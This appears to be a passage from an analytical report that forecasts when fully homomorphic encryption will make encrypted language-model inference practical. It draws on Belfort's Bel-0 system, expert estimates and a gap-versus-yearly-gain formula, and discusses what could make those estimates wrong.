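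Belfort's plans are more credible than most companies' announcements because it has delivered a working system that others can test. It had also raised $6 million by September 2025 and won a contract from DARPA, according to Tech.eu's *KU Leuven spinoff Belfort unveils encrypted-compute accelerator and raises $6M* (2025). It will need more money to build chips. Its next claim will be easy to check in 2027.

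Researchers without a product to sell have been more cautious and give no dates, though they also work on the problem. Lim and colleagues wrote in 2026 that existing systems "remain far from practical deployment". Bel-0 has since generated text under encryption, but Lim and colleagues' judgement about deployment still holds for everything beyond short prompts.

Kun wrote in September 2026 that the best encrypted language models were "still very far away from being practical", citing speeds of seconds per token and the need to send every token back to the client. Bel-0 overcame both problems within three months. It also needs 45 GB of evaluation keys, compared with the hundreds of gigabytes Kun gave for those models. Kun builds FHE tools for a living, and Faisal reports that Google is Belfort's first customer, so his position would, if anything, incline him to optimism.

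Trivedi rates three topics, only one of them FHE, between 1 and 3 on a readiness scale whose lowest levels stand for basic research and laboratory experiments. He assigned the levels himself and labels them conjecture. The FHE topic is the private training of models, which is much harder than using them, and his literature search ended in early 2026. The rating is therefore weak evidence of when Bel-0's successors will be ready.

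*FHE can't save us*, a LessWrong forum post about using encryption to contain a dangerous AI, takes the most pessimistic view. It estimates the overhead at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times and calls the idea infeasible, probably for the foreseeable future. Containment is more demanding than private chat or a hospital encrypting a few hundred letters a night, because every powerful model would have to run under encryption all the time, and developers would have no commercial reason to pay for this.

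Harack and colleagues judge that in 2025 states could not verify compliance with international agreements on computations in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their estimate is for trusted hardware and a neutral data centre, and they give no date for FHE. Governments that need verification by 2030 therefore have little reason to wait for FHE to become practical.

Some predictions in older announcements committed their makers to very little. Zama's *Homomorphic Encryption and LLM*, written when ChatGPT was new, promised progress towards fully encrypted language models "in the coming years". That has come true, though another company got there first with a different encryption scheme. Cornami (2025) announced in September that it and its partner DESILO had deployed an encrypted language model with "real-world speed and accuracy". A year later, Kun, who works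 with Cornami, still knew of no encrypted language model that was close to practical. Either the deployed model was very small or "real-world speed" meant something other than what chatbot users would expect.

In 2009, the security expert Bruce Schneier reported Gentry's estimate that encrypting a Google search would multiply the computation by about a trillion, and that Moore's law would take 40 years to make up for it. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so the forecast assumed one doubling per year. After 17 years, an encrypted language model takes between tens of thousands and a hundred thousand times as much computation as an ordinary one. The ratio has fallen by a factor of about 2.7 per year, mostly because cryptographers found better algorithms, which the forecast did not account for.

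### From a gap to a number of years

The same reasoning gives a formula for any forecast:

years = log(gap) / log(yearly gain)

If encrypted computation is 600 times too expensive and its cost halves every year, the gap falls to 300 times after one year and 150 times after two, and closes after a little more than nine years.

| Gap | Example | Gain of 2 per year | Gain of 4 per year | Gain of 10 per year |
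|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A 27-billion-parameter chatbot at reading speed | 3.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |
| 600 | WIRED's cost ratio for Bel-0 | 9.2 years | 4.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 29,000 | Bel-0 for one user, compared with a hosted model | 14.8 years | 7.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 100,000 | CORDIS's upper figure for FHE on ordinary processors | 16.6 years | 8.3 years | 5.0 years |

CORDIS is the European Commission's database of research projects, and the last figure comes from its description of a Belfort project.

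The estimated time depends more on the assumed yearly gain than on the exact size of the gap. A 100,000-fold gap closes sooner at a fourfold yearly gain than a 600-fold gap does at a twofold one. GPU generations alone give a gain of about 1.2-fold per year, while software improved one benchmark 28-fold during 2026. The long-run figure of 2.7-fold per year is a more sensible basis than either because it covers good and bad years. It is still rough, since it comes from comparing an estimate for a web search with measurements of a language model.

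Customers also don't need the gap to close completely. If they will pay ten times the ordinary price for privacy, the wait shortens by 3.3 years at a twofold gain per year, and by 1 year at a tenfold gain per year.

If speed increases by a factor of 2.7 per year, the chatbot with 27 billion parameters would reach reading speed after two and a half years, in the middle of 2029. Its price would take a little longer to fall to 5 cents for a 500-token answer. Belfort's estimate for shared GPUs implies that such an answer from a model of that size would cost about 60 cents in 2027, and the remaining 12-fold reduction would take until about the end of 2029 or 2030.

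Suppose customers accept ten times the price of an unencrypted frontier model, and the present ratio of 29,000 also applies to large models. At a gain of 2.7 times per year, closing the remaining factor of 2,900 would take eight years, until about the end of 2034. A yearly gain of 2 times would move the date to 2038, and a gain of 10 times would move it to 2030. If the model is a mixture of experts and an encrypted server has to run 16 times as many experts as an unencrypted one, the middle estimate moves to about 2037.

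### What could make these estimates wrong

**Ordinary computing also improves**, so the formula measures the gap against a target that may move. If encrypted computation becomes 4 times as fast each year and ordinary computation twice as fast, the ratio between them only halves each year, and a gap of 600 takes nine years to close instead of four and a half. The long-run figure of 2.7 already allows for this, because it compares two ratios, each based on the hardware of its time, but the factor of 28 from 2026 does not. For live chat, the target is reading speed, which is fixed, so any speedup in encrypted computation narrows the gap by its full amount.

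**Models keep growing.** An encrypted version of today's best model might arrive only after customers are used to something much better. The encrypted model would always be several years behind the strongest one available, which would matter to a bank that wants the best model but not to one that only wants its letters sorted.

**Proofs add another factor.** The most efficient proofs so far multiply the server's work by roughly 10 to 100. At an improvement of 2.7 times per year, a factor of 10 adds 2.3 years and a factor of 100 adds 4.6. Proofs might improve faster than encryption because the field is younger. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proofs about unencrypted models used to take many orders of magnitude more computation than the models themselves, and that several groups have narrowed the gap in the past two years. But a proof about an encrypted model must cover far more arithmetic.

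**AI may find better algorithms.** FHE software suits automated search because a program can check a new routine's output against that of a slower, trusted one. But not every discovery will help FHE. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that a Fourier transform of n numbers can be computed in about n√(log n) operations, compared with about n log n for the standard method. FHE software could use the faster method in its own transforms only if each of the method's constants has a counterpart modulo a prime. Someone would have to check this for the primes that FHE uses.

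Even if the method carries over, it would not change the forecasts much. For 65,536 numbers, log n is 16 and its square root is 4, so the two formulas differ by a factor of only four. New algorithms of this kind also tend to have large constant factors that the formulas leave out. Transforms that took no time would make the programs that Daksha and colleagues measured only about three times as fast, and better-tuned software would gain less. A faster bootstrap or a smaller evaluation key would help far more.

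**Attacks may improve too.** If new attacks forced designers to double the length of their polynomials, the slower operations would set progress back by only about nine months, assuming a 2.7-fold speedup each year. The larger keys would also need more memory. If cryptographers had to give up the ring structure, none of these estimates would apply.

Progress also depends on funding for enough people to work on the problem, and that money may run out if too few customers want the result. Enclaves and local models are much cheaper, and laptops can run better models each year. An encrypted service therefore needs clients for whom neither is good enough. Hospitals, banks and governments may pay for it. If too few of them do, the yearly gain will fall back towards what new GPUs provide. At a factor of 1.2 per year, a 600-fold gap would take 35 years to close.
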